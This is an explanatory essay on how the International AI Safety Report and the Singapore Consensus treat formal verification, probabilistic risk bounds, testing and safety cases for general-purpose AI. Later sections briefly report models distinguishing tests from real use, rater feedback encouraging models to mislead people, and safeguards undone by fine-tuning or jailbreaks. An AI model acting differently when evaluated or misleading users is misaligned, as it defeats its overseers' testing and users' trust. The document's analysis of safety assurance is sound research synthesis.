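# Formal Safety Guarantees in the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

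## The two documents and how they were written

Large international groups of scientists wrote the International AI Safety Report ("the Report") and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities ("the Consensus"), which describe the state of research on making artificial intelligence safe. The Report is a series of evidence reviews that began in 2024. The Consensus is a list of research priorities, with editions from 2025 and 2026. Both deal with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. This includes large language models (the systems behind chatbots), models that handle images or sound, and "agents" that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

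Engineers who build jet engines or nuclear reactors work to standards that quantify the risk of a dangerous failure, and for some computer programs they can prove that a particular fault will never occur. What do the Report and the Consensus establish about whether anyone can do the same for general-purpose AI? How far does their wording, which went through several rounds of comment, reflect what scientists in general believe?

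### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the UK government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty countries at the summit agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI through an independent international report, and the UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. He explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that his model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the scientists who write the Report have full discretion over its content.

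The Report's mandate is to synthesise existing research. It makes no policy recommendations, and Bengio noted that the people who set up the project had asked for this. Its statements about what researchers can or cannot prove therefore describe the literature at a certain date and do not advise governments on whether to demand proof.

The first edition, the Interim Report, appeared in May 2024 in time for a summit in Seoul. Bengio (2024), in *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, counted 75 contributing experts, but most of them did not write the text. Thirty-two sat on an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated one member. Another 26 were senior advisers, mostly well-known researchers. That left fewer than twenty people to draft the report. The panel helped settle the scope at the start and later commented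 on the full draft. A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) managed the work.

The roles have stayed much the same since, and the 2026 Report describes them most fully (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 people write the Report under the chair, two lead writers and the chapter leaders. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the government-nominated panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. For the 2026 edition, the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which build systems that the Report assesses. The writers consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate", so reviewers can object to a passage but cannot remove it.

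Every edition also carries a disclaimer. In 2024 and 2025 it stated that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported the work. The 2026 edition softens this to "does not necessarily represent". The chair alone takes ultimate responsibility. Being listed as a contributor is therefore weak evidence that a person agrees with any one sentence, and even weaker evidence for a sentence about mathematical guarantees, since only some of the contributors specialize in them.

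The first full edition, the 2025 Report, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. It involved 96 experts (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*), and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had joined the bodies that nominate panel members. After the writing was finished on 5 December 2024, but before publication, OpenAI released early test results for a model named o3, which did much better than any earlier model on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to consider these results when reading the risk assessments.

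One response to that problem was to publish shorter updates between the full editions. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* that the field moves too fast "for a single yearly publication to keep pace". That update came out in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and the risks that follow from them. The Second Key Update, published in November 2025, is more relevant to proof because it covers technical safeguards and risk management.

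The 2026 Report is the latest full edition. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced it on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which mentions over 100 experts. The report has a narrower scope than before. It covers "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the panel represents 29 nations plus the UN, the OECD and the EU, which the 2026 material repeatedly describes as "over 30 countries and international organisations". The United States is missing from the 2026 list, although its Department of Commerce had supplied a panel member for both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report.

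Bengio also co-chairs, with Maria Ressa, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body that released its own preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes his remark at the release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That remark comes from the UN panel's press release, not the International AI Safety Report.

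### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus came out of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a meeting held on 26 April 2025 as part of the Singapore Conference on AI. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, each in an individual capacity. They came from universities, AI companies, civil society and government bodies. The Consensus appeared on 8 May.

That speed was possible because the participants worked on an existing text. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how a planning committee of eight first produced a consultation draft. The members were Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Luke Ong, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. The draft went to everyone at the conference and changed over several rounds as participants commented in writing and in person. The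 aim was to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The committee therefore chose the initial headings and topics, and the other participants could add to them or argue with them.

Much of the raw material came from the Report. The committee drew on the 2025 Report together with research agendas from, among others, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The Consensus takes its definition of general-purpose AI from the Report, and each of its three main chapters names the part of the 2025 Report to which it corresponds. The first chapter is about assessing risks, the second about developing trustworthy systems, and the third about controlling systems once they are in use. This arrangement follows the principle of defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Proposals for guarantees belong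 mainly to the chapter on development. (The introduction describes the Report as "backed by 33 governments", which is a slip: the 33 are 30 countries and three international organisations.)

The two documents make different kinds of claims. The Report summarises evidence, so a reader can check any statement in it against the studies. The Consensus lists research that its contributors would like to see done, which can include methods that nobody has shown to work, and it often acknowledges this. For example, it says that present tools for model editing (making small, precise changes inside a trained model) are limited in their effectiveness, and it lists better tools as a goal. An entry in the Consensus is evidence that its contributors think a line of research is worth pursuing, but not that the research will succeed.

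The organisers call the text a living document on the Singapore Conference on AI's page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and they have since revised it. A second exchange took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition followed in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. All eight members of the first committee returned in a steering committee of fourteen. Casper and Mindermann (2026) call the new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. It makes societal resilience, which means preparing institutions for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop, a fourth main chapter. It also comes with a new companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Policy research remains outside the scope, although a new note sorts the research priorities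 by policy area for governments and funders.

### Testing, specification and verification

The way developers make general-purpose AI models helps explain why proof is an open question. An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote, and another programmer can read it and work out what it will do. Developers instead train a general-purpose AI model, using a computer to adjust a very large set of numbers, the parameters, until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. The finished model, a neural network, can have trillions of parameters. No single parameter stands for a rule that a person could look up, and the Interim Report calls most of the inner workings "inscrutable", even to the developers.

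Developers mostly find out what a model does by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. The Interim Report calls these tests spot checks. They are useful for finding weaknesses, but they give no quantitative guarantee, because the same model may behave differently with another user, in other circumstances or after later adjustments. There are 50,000^100, or roughly 10^470, possible 100-word prompts if each word can be any of 50,000, so no test programme can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

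Attackers look for inputs that developers haven't tested. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that people using specially designed inputs to get round a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. AI developers reported that figure, which covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. It measures only some known attacks, and a better attack could succeed more often. Tests have also recently become harder to trust. According to the 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

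The Consensus borrows three terms from systems engineering to describe what a developer would have to show, and a lift makes a convenient example. A *specification* is a precise statement of how the system should behave. For the lift, one line of it might be that the doors never stand open while the car is moving. *Validation* means checking that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users or of society, or in the short form that Tegmark and colleagues use, "did I build the right system?" A hospital lift could obey every line of its specification and still fail validation because a bed does not fit inside. *Verification* means giving evidence or proof that the system meets its specification: "did I build the system right?" (Elsewhere in AI policy the same word can refer to checking whether a country or company complies with an agreement, which is a different matter.)

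Verification can establish a lot about the lift. Suppose the controller tracks only which of ten floors is nearest, whether the car is going up, going down or standing still, and whether the doors are open or shut. That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. An engineer can check all of them and confirm that no command leads from a permitted state to one in which the car moves with its doors open. The result is a proof about the controller, but it doesn't cover a broken door sensor because the engineer has assumed that the sensor works.

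With a language model, the trouble starts earlier, at the specification. Developers would struggle to write "be helpful and do no harm" precisely enough to check, and a substitute they can measure may be the wrong one. Tegmark and colleagues describe a chatbot that is trained to say things its users approve of and learns to pander to their opinions. It does well on the developers' measure but fails validation, because users need accurate answers more than agreeable ones, and a perfect proof that it maximises approval would not help them.

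The Consensus also defines verification broadly. The definition, which is the same in both editions, covers "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. Both a week of trial rides in the lift and the check of all 60 states would count, although the rides show only that nothing went wrong that week.

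## What counts as a safety guarantee

This definition of verification is so broad that it covers evidence of very different strength, and the word "guarantee" is just as loose. It can mean at least three things: a proof that a system behaves correctly in every case its assumptions cover, an upper bound on the probability that it fails, or an inference from successful tests. Each can mislead in a different way, which is easier to see in an example with numbers.

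### One drug pump, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a hospital pump controls the level of a substance in a patient's blood, as an insulin pump controls sugar. Too low a level is dangerous, so the specification is that no dose may take the patient below 4.0 units. Each dose is the same size, and doctors believe it lowers the level by at most 1.0 unit. The engineer programs the controller to give a dose only when the sensor reading is 5.2 or more.

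To prove that the pump meets its specification, she assumes that the sensor's error is always below 0.2 units. A reading of at least 5.2 then means that the true level is above 5.0, and after a fall of at most 1.0 it is still above 4.0. The argument covers every possible reading, including ones that no sensor has ever produced. This is formal verification: mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, given stated assumptions. (The specification has a gap, incidentally. A pump that never gives a dose meets it perfectly.)

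Now suppose the sensor is less accurate than its data sheet specifies and can be wrong by up to 0.5 units. A patient whose true level is 4.7 gets a reading of 5.2, the pump gives the dose, and the level drops to 3.7. The engineer's proof is still correct, but it doesn't protect patients whose sensors fall short of the specification. She can prove a new result by assuming an error of up to 0.5 and raising the threshold to 5.5, but some patients will then wait longer for a dose they need.

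Sensor manufacturers seldom give an absolute limit on error. They are more likely to supply a probability distribution, with many small errors and a few large ones. The engineer might use it to calculate that the chance of a harmful dose during one course of treatment is at most one in a million. This is a quantitative safety guarantee, a justified upper bound on the probability that a system breaks its specification. Unlike the proof, it allows for some failures, but both depend on a description of the sensor and the patient that could be wrong.

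Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what that dependence does to very small probabilities. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a chance of one in a billion, they point out, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the harmful event and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

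For the pump, P(X | A) is at most one in a million. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that her model of the sensor and the patient is wrong. Her calculation sets no limit on harm in that case, so the only value she can safely use for P(X | not A) is 1:

P(X) ≤ 0.000001 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01.

The overall bound is about 1%, ten thousand times weaker than the one she calculated. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so even if a better calculation within the same model gave one in a billion, the overall bound would still be about 1%.

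That 1% is an upper bound, not a forecast. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report gives the chance of catastrophe as one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the engineer had good evidence that a wrong model would lead to harm in only one treatment in a thousand, her own figure would fall from 1% to about 11 in a million. That evidence would have to come from outside the model. A wrong model would also be wrong for every pump of that design at once, whereas the failures that a model allows for are scattered among patients.

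Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often careful people make mistakes, which bears on whether a 1% chance of error is too pessimistic. Hospital studies suggest that roughly 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. They thought risk analysts would do better, and took one mistake in a thousand as a reasonable figure for a single simple calculation. They also separated calculation errors from errors in the model and in the background theory. Checking the steps of a proof by computer can remove most calculation errors, but it cannot show whether a sensor works as well as the engineer assumed.

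Finally, the engineer could run the pump instead of analyzing it mathematically. Suppose it completes 3,000 independent treatments without a harmful dose. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no failures, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With n = 3,000, the limit is 0.0998%, or about one in a thousand. If the true rate were higher, the pump would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 treatments without a harmful dose.

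When a side effect never appears in n patients, drug-safety specialists use the rule of three to estimate the upper limit on its rate as 3 divided by n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug may still have a side effect that never appeared in a trial. By the same rule, a claim of at most one failure in a million needs about three million treatments without a failure, and a claim of one in a billion needs about three billion.

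Even these numbers hold only if the tests are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Giving 3,000 doses to one healthy volunteer does not count as 3,000 independent tests, and a trial on adults gives no bound for children. These conditions are even harder to meet for a chatbot, because attackers choose their inputs. If one prompt in ten million makes the chatbot give dangerous instructions, a developer who tries prompts at random will probably never find it, but an attacker searching for it might.

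Testing has one advantage over the other two methods, in that it involves the actual sensor and actual patients. Any amount of proving could miss a sensor error of 0.5, but a trial that compared the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements would probably reveal it.

### The condition in "a 100% guarantee"

The 2025 Consensus contains a sentence about formal verification that is easy to misread. Tegmark and colleagues write there that it provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The statement is correct, but the certainty applies to the step from the assumptions to the conclusion and not to the conclusion itself. In the notation of probability,

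P(specification met | assumptions hold) = 1,

and all that follows about the system is

P(specification met) ≥ P(assumptions hold).

An engineer who is 99% sure that her sensor and dose model are both accurate can therefore be at least 99% sure that the pump is safe, but even a perfect proof cannot raise that lower bound. To raise it, she has to learn more about the sensor or the patients, or prove the result from weaker assumptions. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reports that call a catastrophe impossible. The probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound, P(X | A), can be zero while P(X) is not.

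The word "specified" also matters, because once an assumption is written down, somebody can test it, for instance by taking the sensor to a laboratory. But the engineer has also relied on assumptions she may not have written down, such as that the pump's processor runs the program as written, that the battery lasts, and that the nurse connects the pump to the right patient. Engineers can list nearly everything that a proof about a short piece of software depends on, but for a machine attached to a person the list is much longer, and it's hard to know when it is complete.

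Right after that sentence, Tegmark and colleagues turn to "quantitative risk bounds", which they compare with the safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, and give proofs about AI-written code as an example. This treats two kinds of guarantee as one. An engine standard that limits dangerous failures to a tiny rate still allows a few, while a proof about code rules them out completely as long as its assumptions hold. Another passage of the same document distinguishes between systems that are certain to meet their specification and those that "meet it with a probability that can be guaranteed". The 2026 edition no longer includes the sentence about a 100% guarantee.

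### World model, specification and verifier

The Consensus relies on the same paper for both passages, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). Bengio, Russell and Tegmark co-wrote the paper and were also on the committee that drafted the Consensus. The paper uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative guarantees. Each approach has three components.

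The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the pump, it consists of the statement about sensor error and the statement that a dose lowers the level by at most 1.0. The *safety specification* states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. For the pump, the level must never fall below 4.0. The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the model, and produces a certificate that other people can check. The two-step proof serves this purpose for the pump.

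The arrangement is meant for systems much less transparent than a threshold rule. For example, the pump's controller could be a large neural network that recommends doses of varying size based on the patient's whole medical record. Before the patient receives a dose, the verifier takes the latest reading, subtracts the largest possible sensor error and the largest fall that a dose of that size could cause, and allows the dose only if the result is at least 4.0. The guarantee holds even if nobody understands how the network chooses doses, provided that the verifier's model is right and that no dose reaches the patient by another route.

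Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale, ordering the methods by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Scale | Lowest level | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | No explicit model; the training data carry the assumptions implicitly | Models that human experts have fully audited, then models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws; at the top, specifications that hold in every possible world |
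| Safety specification | 0 to 7 | No specification | A complete statement of what people might want in every context |
| Verifier | 0 to 10 | No quantitative guarantee | Estimates that converge on the right answer (6 and 7), then sound bounds on the probability of failure (from 8) |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at levels 8 to 10 on the verifier's scale. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, explains the difference between levels 7 and 8 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. At level 8 or 9, someone can prove, for instance, that there is at most a 1% chance of a component's temperature exceeding 15°C. At levels 6 and 7, the proof shows only that the computer's estimate would approach a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough. When it stops after an hour or a week, the estimate may still be too low because the computer has not yet come across some rare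 way for the system to fail. More computing makes the estimate more trustworthy, but no one can be certain at any particular moment that the bound holds.

Ammann raises these distinctions in reply to critics who think the framework's supporters are promising a failure rate of zero. She calls the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy, and she is right, because a sound bound of 1% on the failure rate is neither. The grades also show that calling a system "guaranteed safe" conveys little by itself. A developer could combine a verifier of the highest grade with a world model that is an unreadable neural network, and would then have a valid proof about a simulator that nobody understands.

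A world model has to be *sound*, meaning that everything it implies about the world is true, but it does not have to be exact. Ammann gives the example of a model that contains only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That claim can be true without predicting the temperature, and using it does not require a full description of the starting conditions. Similarly, "a dose lowers the level by at most 1.0" is true of a patient whose level falls by 0.3 and of one whose level falls by 0.9.

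The engineer can make the guarantee sounder by making a more cautious assumption. If she allows for falls of up to 1.5, her assumption covers more patients, but the pump gives fewer doses. If she allows for a fall of any size, the assumption can't fail, but the verifier will never approve a dose. A useful guarantee needs a model with assumptions broad enough to be true but narrow enough to let the system do its job. Much of the disagreement about guaranteed safe AI is over whether such models exist for complicated settings.

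Supporters also propose ways to limit the damage when a model is wrong. A monitor can compare events with the model's predictions while the system runs, and switch to a simpler backup when the two differ. For example, if a patient's level falls by 1.3 after a dose, the pump stops and alerts a nurse. If such a monitor caught 99 out of 100 wrong models before they did any harm, the bound on harm for the pump would fall from about 1% to about 0.01%, though the 99 in 100 figure would itself need evidence. A monitor helps less when the first wrong action does the damage, as when the level falls from 4.7 to 3.7 in one step and the nurse arrives too late.

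Another proposal is to have each guarantee cover a shorter period. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of leading to a situation that the model describes wrongly, the chance that the model holds for n decisions is 0.99^n, which is 99% for one decision but only 37% for a hundred. Ammann describes systems that operate for a fixed period and then go into a safe mode unless the verifier approves another. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system, and the verifier checks only that a more conservative controller could still return the system to safety from its current state. That guarantee needs to cover only a few steps ahead.

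### Why advocates want more than tests

The main argument for formal guarantees is that nobody can test a system on every input or in every environment it will meet. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a self-driving car tested for a million miles. If the car had no accidents, the rule of three would put its accident rate below about three per million miles under similar driving conditions. It would give no bound for kinds of road or weather that the test didn't include. A proof can cover a road that no car has driven on, as long as the world model includes roads of that kind.

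The argument is stronger for models that can tell a test from real use, because they may behave differently in each. A verifier that checks every proposed action against a world model does not depend on the system behaving as it did in testing.

Ammann also thinks that developers of sufficiently capable AI should have to demonstrate that it is safe, as companies that build aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must do for their products. She adds that the public can debate a written safety specification, which is hard to do with instructions that a company keeps secret. She also argues that developers could use one world model and one specification for many AI systems, so the cost of each guarantee would fall over time.

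Critics object that such guarantees apply to a simplified model and not to the world. Ammann concedes this, but replies that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least requires people to state them. The pump example partly supports her, because the written limit of 0.2 gave somebody a number to check the sensor against. But writing down assumptions for a pump is weak evidence that anyone can do it for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, where each of the three components faces practical obstacles. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will succeed.

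### Verifying an agreement

In some passages of the Consensus, "verification" means checking compliance with regulations or international agreements, not whether an AI system meets its specification. In the chapter on control in the 2025 edition, Tegmark and colleagues write that mechanisms built into computer chips could help in "verifying compliance, even for international agreements and across borders". Casper and Mindermann give more detail in the 2026 edition, describing trusted hardware that could confirm who is running what, where and on how large a scale. A regulator or treaty partner could then rely on this information without seeing a company's trade secrets.

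This is verification in the arms-control sense, and success in one sense does not bring success in the other. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing power used to train any one model. Records from the chips could show that a company kept within the limit without showing whether its model is safe. A developer could also prove a safety property of a system that was trained in breach of the agreement.

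The glossaries in both editions define verification only as checking whether a system meets its specification. Both introductions list "certain verification mechanisms" among the areas where rival companies or countries might cooperate, but don't specify which sense of verification applies. A reader who relied on the glossary would conclude that rivals may want to share methods for proving that AI systems are safe. Later passages about chips suggest that the phrase refers at least partly to checking whether rivals are keeping their promises.

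The two activities could support each other. A proof certificate is useful between parties who distrust each other because the recipient can check it without taking the developer's word. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties. If an agreement required a certificate for any AI system that controls a power grid, a foreign inspector could check the mathematics. The inspector would also need to know that the system running the grid was the one the certificate described, which a record from the hardware might show but a proof could not.

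## The Report's verdict on guarantees from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, the Interim Report stated in a heading of its executive summary that "no currently known method provides strong assurances or guarantees" against harm from general-purpose AI. It explained that existing methods had not reliably prevented even overtly harmful outputs in real use. Developers were therefore far from being able to prove, for example, that a chatbot would never give criminal advice to a persistent user.

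### Passages on proof in the Interim Report

The Interim Report has no chapter on proof. The subject comes up in sections on other topics, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and alignment (making a system act in line with its developer's goals). The glossary defines "guardrails" and "red-teaming" but has no entry for guarantees, verification or safety cases.

Most passages that cite a source cite *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, which came out in the same month as the Interim Report. One instead cites *GoEX* (2024), in which Patil and colleagues design software for running the actions that a language model proposes.

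| Section | Subject | Position | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Interpretability | Interpretations of a model "cannot be used to make formal guarantees" | None |
| 4.4.1 | Technical risk factors | Computer scientists cannot guarantee that "System X will not do Y" | Patil and colleagues |
| 4.4.1 | Technical risk factors | Some researchers believe that developers could build systems that "can be proven safe" | Dalrymple and colleagues |
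| 5.1 | Risk management | No single method offers "full or partial guarantees of safety" | None |
| 5.2.1.2 | Alignment techniques | Practically useful, provable guarantees "are not possible" with present models and methods | Dalrymple and colleagues, for the approach |
| 5.2.3.2 | Robustness | Proofs could in theory cover every attack, but not with current models | Dalrymple and colleagues, for the idea |
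| 5.2.5 | Inner workings of models | Checkable explanations "could yield quantitative safety guarantees" | Dalrymple and colleagues |
| 6 | Conclusion | "no existing techniques currently provide quantitative guarantees" | None |

The Report discusses guarantees most fully in its passage on alignment techniques. The surrounding paragraphs cover feedback from human raters and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, so guarantees appear there as one more way of building a well-behaved system. They appeal to the Report's writers for the same reason they appeal to Dalrymple and colleagues, which is that a mathematical bound could hold in situations that nobody tested. But the Report concludes that "practically-useful, provable guarantees of safety" are out of reach for present general-purpose models. The qualifier "practically-useful" matters because researchers had by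 then worked out in detail how some very small networks carry out very simple tasks, which does not help the developer of a model with billions of parameters.

The robustness passage is about attacks. In adversarial training, developers construct inputs that make a model misbehave, then train it to handle them correctly. They need an example of a failure before they can fix it, and there are far too many possible inputs to search. A proof would not need examples. For a network that recognises road signs in photographs, a robustness proof might establish that it still reports a stop sign when any of the pixels become lighter or darker by up to 2%, which covers an enormous number of pictures that nobody has taken.

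The Report suggests that such proofs would in theory "cover all possible attacks", but they would cover only attacks that the specification describes. A specification that limits pixel changes to 2% would not cover a sticker on the sign, which changes a few pixels by much more. For a chatbot, even defining an equivalent limit is hard, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording can preserve it.

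The idea in section 5.2.5 avoids examining the network's inner workings, as the verifier for the drug pump did. A neural network might draw up a railway timetable by a process that nobody can follow, but a short program can check that the timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once. The section suggests that networks could similarly generate explanations that people can check, and that these might lead to quantitative guarantees. How to do this efficiently was still an open problem.

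In all three sections, the citation to Dalrymple and colleagues supports the hopeful part of the passage, and the discouraging part has no citation. A reviewer can seldom cite a paper to show that a method does not exist, so the omission isn't necessarily careless. But it leaves the verdict resting largely on the writers' knowledge of the field, rather than on a theorem or experiment that a reader could look up. The writers also limit the verdict to the present, with words such as "currently" and "with current models and methods", and none of the passages rules out guarantees in principle.

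### A guarantee about privacy

Mathematicians can already prove some things about general-purpose AI. The Interim Report says in section 5.5, on privacy, that developers may be able to offer "strong privacy guarantees" when they adapt a model to medical or financial records, provided they first trained it on public internet data.

The best-known guarantee of this kind is differential privacy, which the 2025 Report lists among the methods for protecting personal data. Let M be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be two sets of records that are identical except that D includes one extra patient. A procedure with the strictest form of differential privacy satisfies

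P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set S of possible trained models, and the same inequality with D and D′ exchanged. The smaller the number ε, the stronger the protection. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If a model trained without the patient's record has a 2% chance of producing some embarrassing sentence about her, then including her record can raise that chance to at most 2.21%.

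Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training. They can prove the bound because it concerns the training procedure, a program that somebody wrote, rather than the resulting network. The bound therefore doesn't show whether the finished model gives good medical advice. It also doesn't protect people whose details were in the public data. Privacy techniques can make a model much less accurate and are hard to apply to large models. The Report noted that developers had rarely used the approach in products.

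### What changed in the 2025 Report

In January 2025, the 2025 Report said in the corresponding heading of its executive summary only that "in many cases" the best available approaches still had serious limitations, whereas the Interim Report had made an unqualified statement about every known method. But the 2025 Report also said that AI lacks the "quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" available in other safety-critical fields.

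According to the Interim Report, some nuclear regulators require operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Engineers can build up such an estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates to combine. The Interim Report nevertheless says that rough estimates have some value, because trying to make one forces people to state their assumptions.

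The main text of the 2025 edition was more pessimistic than its summary. Section 3.2.1, on technical challenges, states that "it is not yet possible to provide even approximate safety guarantees". An example of an approximate guarantee would be a justified claim that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in about one conversation in 10,000, give or take a factor of ten. That would be very loose by the standards of the nuclear industry, but according to the Report, developers could not offer even this.

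The same section revises the Interim Report's paragraph on the inner workings of models. The 2024 paragraph mentioned researchers who hoped to prove systems safe by checking outputs that people can interpret, rather than the network's internal states. The 2025 version omits these researchers and adds that modern systems "may be too complex to tractably make performance guarantees for". A network spreads each piece of information over many neurons, so researchers may learn a lot about individual parts without being able to predict how the whole network will behave.

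The difficulty of interpreting neural networks is a good argument against guarantees that depend on understanding a network's internals. It is a much weaker argument against approaches like the railway timetable, where the checker never examines the network. The missing sentence was about approaches of this kind, so a reader who had only the 2025 paragraph might conclude that the difficulty rules out both kinds of guarantee.

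Section 3.3, on risk assessment, also mentions "safety guarantees for AI" and safety cases as proposals that would require further research and a change of culture. AI developers tend to build a system first and test it afterwards, whereas engineers in other fields analyse the risks before they finish the design. The Report adds that existing assessment methods provide no "generalisable guarantees or assurances" about how likely or severe a harm is.

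The amount of harm depends on how people use the system. Suppose testers find that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to one in 1,000 medical questions, and that people have ten million conversations with it every day. If 1% of those conversations contain a medical question, the chatbot gives about 100 dangerous answers a day. If 10% do, it gives about 1,000. Real patients may also describe their symptoms less clearly than the testers did, in which case the rate of one in 1,000 is wrong as well.

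The Interim Report's section on alignment uses "safe-by-design" for systems whose construction gives a quantified level of safety. In both editions, the sections on risk management use the similar term "safety by design" to mean keeping users' safety in mind throughout development. The Interim Report's example is a limit on the length of conversations, and the 2025 Report suggests removing dangerous material from the training data and testing for a wide range of risks before release. These precautions are sensible, but they do not put an upper bound on risk.

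### Training, testing and monitoring

Without proofs, developers rely first on training. They show a model examples of good behaviour, or have people rate its answers and adjust it to produce more of what the raters prefer. The 2025 Report cites evidence that relying on raters can encourage models to mislead people on difficult questions by making errors harder to spot.

Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability after a model has acquired it, but the 2025 Report warns that current methods tend to suppress these abilities rather than eliminate them. Researchers undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by training it further on only ten examples of harmful text.

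The 2025 Report divides testing into four kinds: fixed sets of questions, red-teaming (in which people or programs search for ways to make the system misbehave), trials under realistic conditions, and studies of long-term effects. The Report calls all four necessary, but not sufficient even in combination. A red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the problem is unlikely, and the result depends on who was in the team and how much access they had. Some outside evaluators had only a few days to test a new model before its release. Users found ways round the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release, and researchers publicised a method that worked reliably three weeks after the release.

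Monitoring takes place while the system is in use. Automatic filters screen requests and answers, and other programs look for unusual behaviour. A person can also approve important decisions. The Interim Report calls human involvement essential when the stakes are high, but points out that it isn't practical for a chatbot with millions of users and helps little when the person doesn't know the subject well enough to notice a mistake.

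### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence of this kind, that a system's risk is acceptably low. According to the Interim Report, companies that make aircraft, medical devices or defence software have to produce one. The developer lists the hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, evaluates the safeguards, and argues that the remaining risk is below the regulator's limit. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, and a regulator who is unconvinced does not have to show that the system is dangerous.

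"Proof" here has its legal meaning, not its mathematical one. A safety case could include a formal proof about one component, but it could also rest entirely on tests and expert judgement. Its conclusion is that the system is safe enough in a particular setting, and competent reviewers might disagree about whether the evidence supports that.

The 2025 Report gives the example that a developer could show that a system is incapable of causing an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if someone ran it on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. This doesn't require predicting how the model will behave. A model that lacks the knowledge to help anyone make a biological weapon can't do so even if an attacker persuades it to try.

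This argument works only until a model gains the ability in question. Early studies suggested that chatbots from 2023 did not make information about biological weapons much easier to obtain than the internet already did. By the time of the 2025 Report, a newer system had sometimes outperformed human experts with internet access at writing plans for producing such weapons, and one company had raised its biological risk assessment for its best model from "low" to "medium". A safety case based on a lack of ability would have been reasonable for the earlier chatbots but doubtful for the newer system. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will stop people from using it, and so needs to know how often those safeguards fail.

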